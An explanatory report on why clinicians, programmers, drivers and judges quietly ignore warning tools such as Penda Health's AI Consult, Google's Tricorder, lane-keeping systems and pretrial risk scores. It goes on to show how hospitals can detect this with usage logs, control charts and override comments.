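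Clinicians with AI Consult also had coaching, peer rankings and regular attention from managers that the others didn't get, so the comparison reflects the effect of that support as well as the software. A hospital that installed similar software without the support might see results closer to those of the first month.

Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. In the group with the tool, the share of visits in which the AI's first check of any section was red fell from 45% to 35%, while in the comparison group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Clinicians with the tool were avoiding problems before the AI flagged them, or at least writing notes that it didn't flag.

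The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Penda would need about 14 visits with the tool to prevent one treatment error, so preventing each error took roughly 48 extra minutes of clinicians' time. This may well be worth it, but clinicians could also reasonably skip a yellow bell when the waiting room is full.

In telephone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered. The study's headline total of 39,849 visits is 270 more than the sum of the two groups (39,579), a gap too small to affect the conclusions.

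OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse and report it, employed several of its authors and selected the doctors who rated the notes. It presents the project as a way of closing the gap between what AI models can do and how people use them. The company has an interest in concluding that models are already good enough and that the remaining problem is getting people to use them. However, the raters didn't know which group they were rating, and the paper openly reports the weak first month.

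### A second trial, with no pressure to use the tool

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later ran a more independent trial of the second version, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. Agweyu and colleagues state that OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice to develop the tool but had no role in the research. Two of the authors, however, held stock options in Penda.

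The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or dying. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

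There were slightly more treatment failures with the tool than without it. The 23% decrease reported in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) appears only after adjustment. The adjustment probably matters so much because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the non-AI group, while another supplied 90 and 585. Adjusting for this is right, but an estimate that changes direction after adjustment isn't strong evidence of a benefit. Study co-author Bilal Mateen told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

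The trial may also have underestimated the tool's benefit. It started in the same company four days after the earlier rollout ended, and many of the clinicians probably took part in both. Some of those working without AI Consult in the trial would have just spent eleven weeks using it. If they had learned to avoid common mistakes, as the falling share of red first checks suggests, their patients would have benefited too.

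Notes improved again. Doctors who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But the tool made no detectable difference to how well clinicians used antibiotics for fever or treated high blood pressure, so better notes didn't reliably mean better care for specific conditions.

This time, nobody offered clinicians incentives to use the tool. A panel of six family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought that 716 of the 1,000 decisions were not justified. At most 232 of those could have been outright rejections, so in at least 484 the clinician had followed some or all of the advice. A record of outright rejections alone would therefore have missed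 at least two thirds of the decisions the panel criticised.

Clinicians can value a tool even if much of its advice makes no difference. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the others were rarely wrong. She described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home, but she got a yellow alert to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She listened, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She could have left the alert unopened, and the log would then have looked much like that of any other visit for a cold.

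## Comparison cases from software, cars and courts

Programmers, drivers and judges also set aside warnings and scores that are meant to prevent harm. Their work has little in common with hospital work, so if they behave like doctors and nurses, the explanation can't be specific to medicine.

### Google's rule for unwelcome warnings

Software companies use static analysis tools, which look for mistakes in code without running it. The tools most Google engineers use apply fairly simple fixed rules rather than learned models.

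Google's early experience with FindBugs, a tool that checks Java code, resembled a hospital's. In 2006 Google began running it every night and listing the results on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), hundreds of engineers then spent a week in May 2009 reviewing 3,954 of the warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

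Google also tried posting the warnings in code review, where a colleague reads each change before it enters the shared code. That attempt ended in 2011, partly because developers had lost confidence in the tool. Engineers could still run FindBugs themselves, but only 35 did in 2014, and 20 of them ran it just once, as Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues report in *Tricorder* (2015).

Tricorder, the platform Google built afterwards, also posts warnings in code review, but its team judges them by what developers do. The team calls a warning an "effective false positive" if a developer sees it and takes no action, even if the warning was correct. A wrong warning that prompts the developer to make the code more readable doesn't count as one. By this definition, nearly 99% of the Alabama hospital's allergy alerts were effective false positives.

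Each warning has a "Not useful" button for anyone who objects to it, a "Please fix" button for the reviewer and, where the software can suggest a correction, an "Apply fix" button for the author. From these clicks, the team calculates

not-useful rate = N / (N + P + A)

where N, P and A are the numbers of clicks on the three buttons. A check with a rate of 10% or more goes on probation, and its author has to show progress in fixing it. Above 25%, the team may switch it off at once. In practice, the team usually works with the author first. The overall rate was typically about 5% in late 2014.

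Google's engineers admit that they first chose the 10% limit somewhat arbitrarily, though it seemed to suit developers. It is useful because each check has an owner who knows what level of complaint is too high and has to respond. For example, roughly once a week, developers complained that a check on text formatting was wrong. The check was right every time, but they had misunderstood its message. The team reworded the message and the complaints stopped.

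Google also made it easy to complain, or to use what Hirschman called voice. By 2018, clicking "Not useful" on a warning automatically sent a report to the team responsible. Ignoring a warning also became less private, because the reviewer could see that the author had ignored it.

Programmers working in a language called Objective-C used to hide all the results of a style checker. When Google removed the setting that let individuals filter results, it started getting bug reports that nobody had filed before, and discovered that a checker meant for C++ had been running on their code. The fault was easy to fix, but the people who could fix it hadn't heard about it because the programmers had been hiding the results.

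### What Google's clicks miss

The not-useful rate doesn't measure effective false positives as Google defines them, because a developer who ignores a warning doesn't click anything. Suppose developers see 1,000 warnings, click to fix 95, mark 5 as not useful and click nothing on the other 900. The not-useful rate is 5 of 100 clicks, or 5%, which is well below the limit, but the developers may have ignored 90% of the warnings.

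The true figure could be much lower than 90%, since many developers fix problems in their own editor without clicking. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings on an average day, and people clicked "Please fix" on 716 and "Not useful" on 48. Most of the rest never appeared in the review because they were about lines the developer hadn't changed, but Google had no way to measure how many results developers saw.

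The code itself provided better evidence that the warnings worked. After Tricorder began flagging one kind of redundant C++ code, the number of instances across Google's code fell sharply, because developers fixed old cases and stopped writing new ones. Counting those instances is closer to measuring whether patients get treated sooner than to counting how many alerts nurses acknowledge.

Hospitals could copy Google's ownership and one-click complaint, but not the 10% limit, because even the second version of Epic's sepsis model was wrong far more often than that. Google can drop a noisy check because it can usually fix a missed bug in a server program quickly and cheaply. A hospital that dropped every alert its doctors ignored would lose some important ones, like the drug alerts that doctors in Seoul wrongly overrode.

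### The same warnings at a different moment

Facebook's experience with Infer suggests that whether people stop using a tool can depend a lot on when its warnings arrive. Infer, another static analysis tool that isn't a learned model, uses formal logic to check, for instance, whether a program could crash because a value is missing.

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes the first deployment of the static analyzer Infer, which ran every night on the code of Facebook's Android app. The team reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The team had worked to get the false positive rate to what it believed was below 20%, but developers fixed almost none of the issues.

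The team then had Infer comment on each new change during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of the issues it reported. The analysis was the same and, according to Distefano and colleagues, so was its false positive rate. Inaccuracy therefore can't explain why developers ignored the first batch. A conflict of goals could explain it only if developers had started caring about crashes when the comments moved to code review.

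Facebook's developers gave two explanations. The first was that a report about old code interrupts their current work, and they have to recall how that code works before they can judge the report. During code review, they already have the code in mind. The second was that a report about an old bug may not be relevant to the developer who receives it, since the bug might have come from someone who had left the company. A comment on a new change goes to the person who just wrote it.

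The move therefore changed who received the reports and when, and probably which bugs they covered. By default, Infer's comments in code review cover only problems introduced by the code change under review, while the nightly run covered code that had already survived testing and use. Google's engineers call this the "survivor effect". In their survey, developers considered 74% of the issues that stopped new code from compiling to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already checked in. Some of Facebook's developers may have reasonably decided that an old bug wasn't worth their time.

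Timing, ownership and importance together account for the difference between almost nothing and 70%. To isolate the effect of timing, Facebook would have had to send the same developers reports of the same kind of new bug, immediately in some cases and the next day in others.

The result still matters for hospitals because a validation study would measure the same accuracy for both deployments. A sepsis alert that reaches a doctor after she has moved on to another patient has much the same problem as the nightly list. Facebook also accepts more false positives from its security tool, Zoncolan, which sends some warnings to an on-call security engineer. Kaiser Permanente similarly sends deterioration alerts to a specialist team.

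### Which drivers leave lane systems on

Many cars warn the driver when they start to drift out of their lane, and some also steer or brake gently to bring the car back. The camera software that detects lane markings may use machine learning, but the rule for the warning is simple. It goes off when the car is leaving its lane and the driver hasn't signalled.

These car systems have a visible off switch, and many stay off until someone turns them on again, so researchers can measure disuse by checking the setting. Switching a system off differs slightly from silent disuse, in which the tool keeps running, and from decommissioning, which is an organisation's decision. As with silent disuse, though, the driver doesn't have to tell the manufacturer why.

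The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, checked the settings of cars that owners brought to dealers for service. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reported that 51% of 983 vehicles had their lane maintenance systems turned on. The rate was 54% for systems that warned drivers by vibrating the seat or steering wheel and 46% for those that warned with a sound.

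In the newest observations, made at ten dealerships around Washington, DC, from August to October 2023, lane systems were on in 87% of 2,384 vehicles (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024, *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*).

| Manufacturer | Vehicles | Lane system on | Steering or braking function on | Main warning besides a visual one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
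| Kia | 41 | 56% | 46% | Sound |
| Hyundai | 202 | 63% | 58% | Sound |
| Honda | 374 | 75% | 56% | Vibration, then sound |
| Ford | 325 | 78% | 35% | Vibration |
| Volvo | 724 | 93% | 89% | Vibration |
| Mazda | 718 | 99% | 97% | Driver's choice |

The fourth column covers only vehicles that have the function. It shows that many Ford drivers had kept the warning on but turned off the steering function, which the overall rate of 78% does not show.

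The rise from 51% to 87% exaggerates the change in drivers' behaviour. The researchers deliberately spent more time at Mazda and Volvo dealers, so these two brands made up 60% of the sample. If each of the six brands counted equally, the rate would be 77%. But use of systems that steer or brake increased at Ford, Honda and Volvo, so the mix of brands explains only part of the rise.

### Annoyance, quality and the off switch

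*Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2018) reports that drivers who had turned their lane systems off thought the warnings distracting and unnecessary. A driver who changes lanes without signalling will get a warning that is correct by the system's rule but useless, much like a sepsis alert for a patient already on antibiotics. In the same study, 93% of front crash prevention systems were on. Those systems interrupt drivers less often than lane systems do, and automatic braking can prevent up to half of front-to-rear crashes, whereas lane warnings have been found to prevent only 3% to 11% of lane-departure crashes. The drivers' choices fit the decision rule fairly well, even if few of them knew these figures.

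How well the system works also seems to affect whether drivers leave it on. In road tests reported in *Exploring Relationships Between Observed Activation Rates and Functional Attributes* (Reagan, Cicchino and Montalbano, 2018), systems from Volvo and Chevrolet steered earlier and kept the car in its lane better than those from other makers. Drivers of those two brands were more likely to leave their systems on.

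Apart from a system's quality, the location of its switch also affects whether drivers leave it on. In 2023, lane systems were on in 93% of vehicles where the switch was in a settings menu and 81% of those where it was a button. After adjusting for manufacturer and other differences, Cox and colleagues estimated that a menu made a system 15% more likely to be on. Some drivers presumably leave a system on because finding the setting is too much trouble. They may also have learned to ignore its warnings. That would be silent disuse, but an inspection would count them as users.

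Factory settings create a similar problem. Only 14% of the vehicles that could give an audible speeding warning had it on. The rate was 2% for Mazda, whose 2017 manual for one model gives "off" as the factory setting. At Hyundai and Kia, the warning was on in 16 of 19 vehicles. Those numbers are small, but they suggest that many of the drivers without the warning had never made a choice about it, so the low overall rate may not mean that drivers dislike it.

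Many drivers seem to think that going slightly over the speed limit doesn't warrant an alert. In a survey that Cox and colleagues cite, 80% of drivers would accept an audible alert at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% would accept one at 1 to 2 mph over. Even a perfectly accurate alert would annoy someone who had decided to drive slightly too fast.

Which?'s *Is technology ruining new cars* explains that the European Union requires several safety systems, including emergency lane-keeping and speed assistance, to switch back on whenever the car starts, so drivers can't turn them off permanently. That probably increases use, but it makes disuse harder to see. An inspector who started the car would find these systems on, even if the owner turned them all off a minute into each journey. Measuring disuse would take a log of button presses or a survey. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated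 by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 56% of more than 500 truck drivers surveyed in Germany said they turned lane-keeping off. That figure isn't comparable with the American 87%, because it is based on truck drivers' own accounts of what they do rather than the setting on one day.

### Kentucky judges and the return of old habits

Courts in many American states give judges a risk score for each defendant, which is meant to help them decide whether the person can safely go home before trial. Kentucky's pretrial scores come from a checklist, not a machine-learning model. Court staff add up points for facts such as previous convictions and missed court dates, and the total places the defendant in a low, moderate or high risk group.

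A law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider the score. It also made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, though a judge could depart from it by giving a reason. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson used records of more than a million criminal cases to compare bail decisions before and after the law and track them over several years.

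Judges changed how they set bail as soon as the law took effect, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. These changes eroded over the next few years as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased somewhat with the additional releases.

The law applied across the state at once, so Stevenson couldn't compare Kentucky's judges with similar judges who were exempt. It also included other criminal justice reforms, which could also have affected bail decisions. But those decisions changed abruptly when the law did, which makes the law a much more likely cause than any gradual trend. The later drift is harder to explain. Judges may have stopped paying attention to the score, or they may have kept reading it but given it less weight after seeing defendants they had released get into trouble.

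Judges also face an incentive that isn't part of the score. The public may blame a judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have caused no trouble. A judge can therefore believe the score is accurate and still demand bail from a moderate-risk defendant.

Some departures from a score don't reflect a legitimate aim. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to depart from the default for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same level of risk. A consistent pattern of overrides can show what influences people's decisions, but not whether that influence is defensible.

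### Virginia judges and young offenders

Virginia uses risk scores in sentencing. For nonviolent crimes such as theft and drug offences, officials built a points checklist from a statistical analysis of past offenders. It applies to people whom the state's sentencing guidelines would otherwise send to prison or jail. If the score is below a cutoff, the guidelines recommend considering an alternative such as probation. The judge is free to ignore the recommendation.

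Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac evaluated the tool in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first circulated in 2019. They compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups pose similar risks but get different recommendations, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff shows that judges are responding to the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac also compared sentencing before and after Virginia adopted the scores to estimate the overall effect on sentences and reoffending.

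The scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Part of the reason was how judges treated young defendants. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges systematically gave them more lenient sentences despite their high risk. Youth adds a lot of points to the score because young people are more likely to reoffend, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency, on the grounds that a young person is less to blame for the same act.

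This is a clearer case of goal mismatch than any of the sepsis alerts. A perfect forecast of reoffending would not remove the disagreement, because the judge also has to decide what punishment the person deserves. Stevenson and Doleac could infer the mismatch because departures were concentrated among young defendants, and a sentencing tradition older than the tool explains that pattern. The overrides alone wouldn't have established it. Someone who looked only at the forecasts would have concluded that the judges were bad at predicting who would reoffend, when many were deliberately accepting a higher risk.

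But this documented difference in aims seems to account for only part of the slow decline in judges' use of the scores. Leniency towards the young was already a tradition when Virginia introduced the scores, so it should have affected sentences from the start. Judges may have gradually lost interest, or worked out for themselves which defendants would score highly and stopped consulting the number.

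## How usage records can detect silent disuse

Stevenson needed years of court records to show that Kentucky's judges were gradually returning to their old habits. A hospital could notice a similar change within weeks, because its software already logs most of the necessary information. But many dashboards only count alerts, which leaves out patients for whom an alert should have fired but didn't.

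Monitoring should therefore start with opportunities, meaning every occasion when the tool should fire or someone should use it. The hospital has to find these without relying on the tool. For a sepsis alert, it could use laboratory results, treatment records and a review of sample charts to identify the patients who had sepsis. It can then check, for each patient, whether the software ran, whether it fired, whether it displayed the alert in time, whether someone read the alert, and whether action followed.

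Suppose an invented hospital has 400 patients with sepsis over a few months.

| Step | Patients remaining | What the data contain for the patients lost here | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient had sepsis | 400 | | |
| Software ran | 380 | No risk score | Missing data, or a ward nobody connected |
| Alert fired | 300 | Scores below the threshold | Low sensitivity, or a broken rule |
| Alert displayed in time | 270 | An alert with no viewer, or one that came after treatment | Wrong recipient, or slow software |
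| Alert read | 150 | An alert closed within a second or two | Habit or overload |
| Action followed | 90 | An alert open for longer, but no new orders | Disagreement, or action outside the record |

Staff acted on a third of the displayed alerts (90 of 270), but on fewer than a quarter of the opportunities (90 of 400). Silent disuse would mostly appear between display and reading, and for 120 patients an alert was displayed but not read. For another 130, no timely alert was displayed, which retraining staff would not fix. The table includes only patients with sepsis, so the hospital would also need a separate count of false alarms.

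### Alerts that broke without anyone noticing

The first three steps depend on the software rather than its users. A hospital should check them before the later steps, or it may blame staff for ignoring alerts that never appeared.

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One involved a reminder to test thyroid function in patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed in another part of the system, and the alert did not fire for patients who started the drug after that. It kept firing for patients who had started earlier, so the number of alerts fell only gradually. Wright discovered the fault in February 2013, when the alert didn't appear during a demonstration.

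The researchers estimated how many alerts were missing by fitting a trend line to counts from normal periods, allowing for quieter weekends. The line predicted 33,293 alerts during the fault, but the system produced only 23,519, or 29% fewer.

They then graphed all 201 active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had also stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Someone had added conditions about sex and smoking to the rule, apparently by accident, and no child could meet them. The researchers estimated that 176,708 alerts were missing over 850 days, though one child could account for several of them.

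Users were much quicker to report unwanted alerts. When a software upgrade tripled the number of alerts, including mammogram reminders for a two-month-old boy, many users complained immediately. Hospitals depend heavily on such complaints. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 senior doctors in charge of hospital information systems. Of these, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, 24 had learned of malfunctions from users, and only six had learned of them from reviewing performance reports. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey can't show how common malfunctions are. A doctor who already ignores an alert is unlikely to report that it has disappeared, so hospitals that wait for complaints will tend to miss failures in the alerts people use least.

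A control chart can help find these failures by plotting a count or rate over time and flagging when it moves further from its usual level than chance would normally explain. In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) tested such charts on five years of data for 226 alerts at Oregon Health & Science University. A reviewer first inspected the graphs by eye and picked out 21 that looked suspicious. Investigators confirmed that four of these alerts had malfunctioned, cleared eight, and could not explain the other nine. Neither users nor analysts had previously noticed any of the four malfunctions. In one case, staff had forgotten to switch a reminder to give patients their flu vaccine before discharge back on for the flu season.

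Only 154 of the alerts had a steady enough history for a control chart. The charts flagged 18 of the 19 suspicious alerts in that group, a sensitivity of 95%, along with 44 others, for a positive predictive value of 29%. These figures measure how well the charts matched the reviewer's visual judgment, not how well they found faults. At most four of the 62 flagged alerts (6%) were confirmed malfunctions, though there may have been more among the 44 that nobody investigated. If most flags are false alarms, a hospital's software team could start to ignore them.

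Gradual failures may need a different detection method from sudden ones. *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (Ray, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) tested six statistical models on four Boston alerts with known faults. Five of the models detected the faults in the lead and vaccination alerts, but the sixth was the one that detected the fault in the thyroid alert.

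These methods all monitor how often an alert fires. A normal firing rate suggests the software is working, but the rate would be the same if nobody had read the alert for a year.

### Did anyone read it?

Usage telemetry can't directly record whether someone read an alert. The closest measure is dwell time, the interval between an alert appearing and someone dismissing it. McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues calculated it for 25,965 drug interaction alerts from three years of records in *Alert dwell time* (2015). The median was 8 seconds, but times ranged from 1 second to 4,913 seconds, or nearly 82 minutes. In the longest case, the prescriber had presumably left the alert open while doing something else.

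Dwell time is better evidence that someone didn't read a warning than that they did. At a typical reading speed of four words per second, a 40-word warning takes ten seconds to read. Someone who closes it after one second hasn't read it in full, though they may have recognised it.

McDaniel and colleagues found that prescribers dismissed the ten most common alerts faster than alerts that appeared only once. Habit or skill could explain this, as with the fastest clicks at Duke. A hospital could try to tell which by rewording a familiar alert. People who still read it should slow down when they first see the new text, while people who dismiss it automatically won't.

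Slow responses can also be informative. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, primary care clinicians often opened an alert without then opening the patient's record. They kept those alerts on screen for a median of 15 seconds, long enough to read a short message and decide it needs no action.

### Did the alert change anything?

The last step of the chain compares the tool's advice with what happened next. The hospital has to decide beforehand what counts as action for each alert and how long to wait for it. In the audit log study, clinicians went straight to the patient's record after 55% of alerts that recommended a medicine, 47% that recommended a test, and only 28% that just gave information. If a hospital combined all three into one response rate, that rate could fall simply because the hospital had started sending more informational alerts.

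Later records can also show whether clinicians did what they said they would do when they overrode an alert. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors responded to 283 of 1,243 blood-pressure alerts by choosing "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". If a doctor did so and recorded the result, the patient's record will contain a second reading.

Another method is to check whether the problem behind the alert goes away. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* applied this method to 11,428 alerts from 1,670 hospital stays. The problem later disappeared for 81% of drug interaction alerts but only 48% of duplicate prescription alerts. This measure can detect when a doctor overrides a warning but changes the prescription the next day. But a problem can also disappear for unrelated reasons, such as the patient finishing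 a course of treatment.

Usage records also miss some responses to alerts. A nurse might read a sepsis alert, go to the bedside, decide that the patient looks well and write nothing down. To estimate how often this happens, someone would have to watch how staff on the ward respond to a sample of alerts.

The opposite error is to credit the alert with things staff would have done anyway. Suppose the hospital runs a random selection of its sepsis alerts in shadow mode, hidden from staff, and doctors order antibiotics or a blood culture within three hours for 45% of those patients. If the figure is 60% when staff can see the alert, the alert changes care for only about 15 patients in 100. If staff then stopped reading the alerts, the response rate would fall to 45%, not to zero. A manager who didn't know about the hidden alerts might see 45% and think the tool was still working.

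The comparison needn't be large. With 200 alerts shown and 200 hidden, a gap of 15 percentage points would be about three times its standard error. But hiding alerts could delay treatment, so it is easiest to justify before launch, when nobody is receiving them, or when the hospital doesn't know whether they help.

Hidden alerts also help because responding to an alert can distort its measured accuracy. Suppose 20 of 100 flagged patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and prompt antibiotics prevent it in ten of them. The records will contain ten cases of sepsis, so the alert's positive predictive value will appear to be 10% instead of 20%. If staff later stop responding, the measured value will rise to 20%, and the alert will seem to have become more accurate.

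The distortion can also make alerts look more accurate than they are. A culture and antibiotics count towards a Sepsis-3 case, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help make its own prediction come true. Measuring accuracy among the hidden alerts avoids both distortions.

### How soon would a chart detect a decline?

Once a hospital has chosen a measure of response, it can track that measure with a control chart. Suppose staff receive 200 alerts per week and normally act on 60% of them. If p is the usual response rate and n is the number of alerts, the standard error of the weekly rate is

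√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/200) = 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points. Control charts commonly put the limit three standard errors from the usual level, which here means a lower limit of 49.6%.

If the response rate falls by two points each week, it will reach 50% in week five and cross the limit in week six, at 48%. Random variation could easily move the signal a week or so earlier or later.

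A cumulative-sum chart adds up small shortfalls instead of judging each week separately. Each week, it subtracts the rate from 60%, subtracts an allowance for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. Analysts commonly set the allowance at half a standard error (1.73 points) and treat a total above five standard errors (17.3 points) as a signal.

| Week | Response rate | Cumulative sum |
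|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 56% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 54% | 6.8 |
| 4 | 52% | 13.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 21.3 |
| 6 | 48% | 31.6 |

The cumulative sum crosses its threshold in week five, only one week sooner than the ordinary chart. An additional test used by Kassakian and colleagues would do equally well here. It signals when two of three consecutive points are more than two standard errors from the average on the same side.

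The cumulative sum is much more useful for detecting a small, lasting drop. If the response rate falls to 56% and stays there, the cumulative sum will typically signal in about eight weeks, while the ordinary chart will take about 29 on average because only an unusually bad week would cross its limit. With these settings, each chart should give a false signal less than once a decade.

That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that each response is independent. One busy doctor or one very sick patient can account for many alerts in a week, so the rate will vary more than the formula predicts. A hospital should set the limits from the variation in its own past data. It should also keep the original baseline, because recalculating the "usual" rate every month would hide a slow decline.

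Usage records can show that behavior has changed without showing why. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system, reviewed about 1,500 alerts and found that 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The clinic's dashboards showed a sharp rise in April 2023 in overrides of one of these alerts, which warned staff that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the patient's infection. A technical group found no fault in the alert's logic. Interviews then identified contributing factors, including the end of the clinic's universal mask requirement for COVID-19 at around the same time.

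### What the average hides

Now suppose the 200 alerts go to 40 clinicians, five each per week, and a quarter of them almost stop responding. Their rate falls from 60% to 10%, while everyone else carries on as before. The average is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%

This is low enough to trigger the control chart, but the chart would look the same if all 40 clinicians had become slightly less responsive. The remedies would be different. A general decline might mean the alerts have become less accurate, whereas if ten clinicians had stopped responding, the hospital could ask them what went wrong. If only five had stopped, the average would be about 54%, which is within the limits.

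The hospital therefore needs records for each user. One week of records isn't enough, because someone who receives five alerts could ignore most of them by chance. Over four weeks, each clinician receives 20 alerts and would normally act on about 12. If the hospital looks into anyone who acts on five or fewer, it will find about 99% of those whose rate has fallen to 10%. In a group of 40 clinicians, it will also wrongly flag slightly under one a year.

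Real clinicians don't all start at 60%, so it makes more sense to compare each one with their own past rate. Emergency doctors and ward nurses may see different patients, and a low rate could be correct for one of them. The hospital should also check whether a clinician is receiving different alerts before concluding that their behavior has changed.

### Complaints in the override box

Some users explain what is wrong, but in comments that few people read. A doctor who overrides an alert can often type a comment, which hospitals keep mainly for audit. At the Boston hospital group that includes Brigham and Women's, a student reviewing overrides noticed that some comments were angry and that the anger seemed justified.

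In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) then investigated alert rules systematically. Of the 282 rules that fired between May 2015 and March 2017, 120 had received at least ten comments. The researchers read a sample of 4,868 comments, checked the complaints against patients' records, and found that 62 of the 120 rules were broken and another 13 needed improvement. Together these made up 27% of all 282 rules, and the true share could be higher because rules with few comments went unchecked. However, "broken" is a broad category, since a single alert that contradicted a rule's stated logic was enough to qualify.

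One alert recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients who were already taking one. Comments included "He is on beta blocker!" and "you are stupid". The rule's list of beta blockers had omitted carvedilol. Another alert warned of low potassium when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number. Fixing this error reduced that alert's firings from 977 per week to 474.

The researchers also tested three ways of ranking the rules so that a hospital could check the worst first.

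| Ranking method | Faulty rules in the top 20 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| How often users commented | 8 | 0.49 |
| Share of comments with words or punctuation that suggest annoyance | 16 | 0.72 |
| Share of comments that a trained text classifier flagged | 17 | 0.74 |

Twenty rules picked at random would include about 12 faulty ones, so the number of comments didn't help identify faulty rules. The list of words expressing annoyance did nearly as well as the classifier and took much less work to build. The accuracy of both may be somewhat inflated because the researchers had also used the comments to decide which rules to investigate.

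Comments can reveal faults that control charts miss. A rule that has been wrong since its first day fires at a steady rate, but it still annoys people. Comments are of little use when an alert fails to appear, because the comment box doesn't appear either. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) includes both incorrect alerts and missing ones among nine cases in which the software mishandled how a patient takes a drug.

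*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes a more direct feedback channel at two American health systems, Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt. Each alert had smiling, neutral and frowning faces, and clicking one opened a comment form. When someone accidentally released a version of an anaesthesia warning that fired for every adult, complaints arrived within minutes of clinics opening. The team fixed the warning within four hours.

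| | Mass General Brigham | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts displayed | 21.3 million | 26.1 million |
| Override comments | 393,444 (1.8%) | 229,826 (0.9%) |
| Ratings with a face | 6,028 (0.03%) | 767 (0.003%) |
| Ratings that were negative | 59% | 80% |

Hardly anyone clicked a face to rate the American alerts, although this took far less effort than finding the right person to complain to. Most of those who did were unhappy, whereas nearly all the ratings in Nairobi were positive. The Kenyan clinicians had asked for the advice they rated, while the American alerts appeared without being requested. Neither set of ratings is a fair sample of what users think.

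One health system received constant complaints that its sepsis alerts were flagging patients who didn't have sepsis. The team decided the main problem was that the alerts didn't explain why they had fired, so it added the relevant risk factors, vital signs and test results. Clinicians reportedly preferred the new version, although it fired just as often. The explanations may have helped them judge the alerts, or may just have made the false alarms less irritating. Response rates before and after the change would have helped settle this.

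Free text isn't always informative. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found that users typed something for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and that 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC". A hospital that makes comments compulsory will probably get more nonsense entries.

### Monitoring the staff

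Records of each user's responses also show how each employee behaves, so staff may reasonably worry about how managers will use them. A nurse who expects a low response rate to count against her has a reason to improve the number without improving care. She can click "acknowledge" if managers count acknowledgements, or leave the alert open while she does something else if they measure dwell time. Doctors in Seoul produced misleading records by accepting a drug warning and then ordering the same drug again, even though there was no sign in the study that anyone was scoring them.

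Measures based on treatment are harder to fake, but gaming them can do more harm. A doctor could raise her score by giving antibiotics to every flagged patient, including the many who don't have sepsis. A hospital that tracks prompt antibiotics should therefore also track unnecessary ones.

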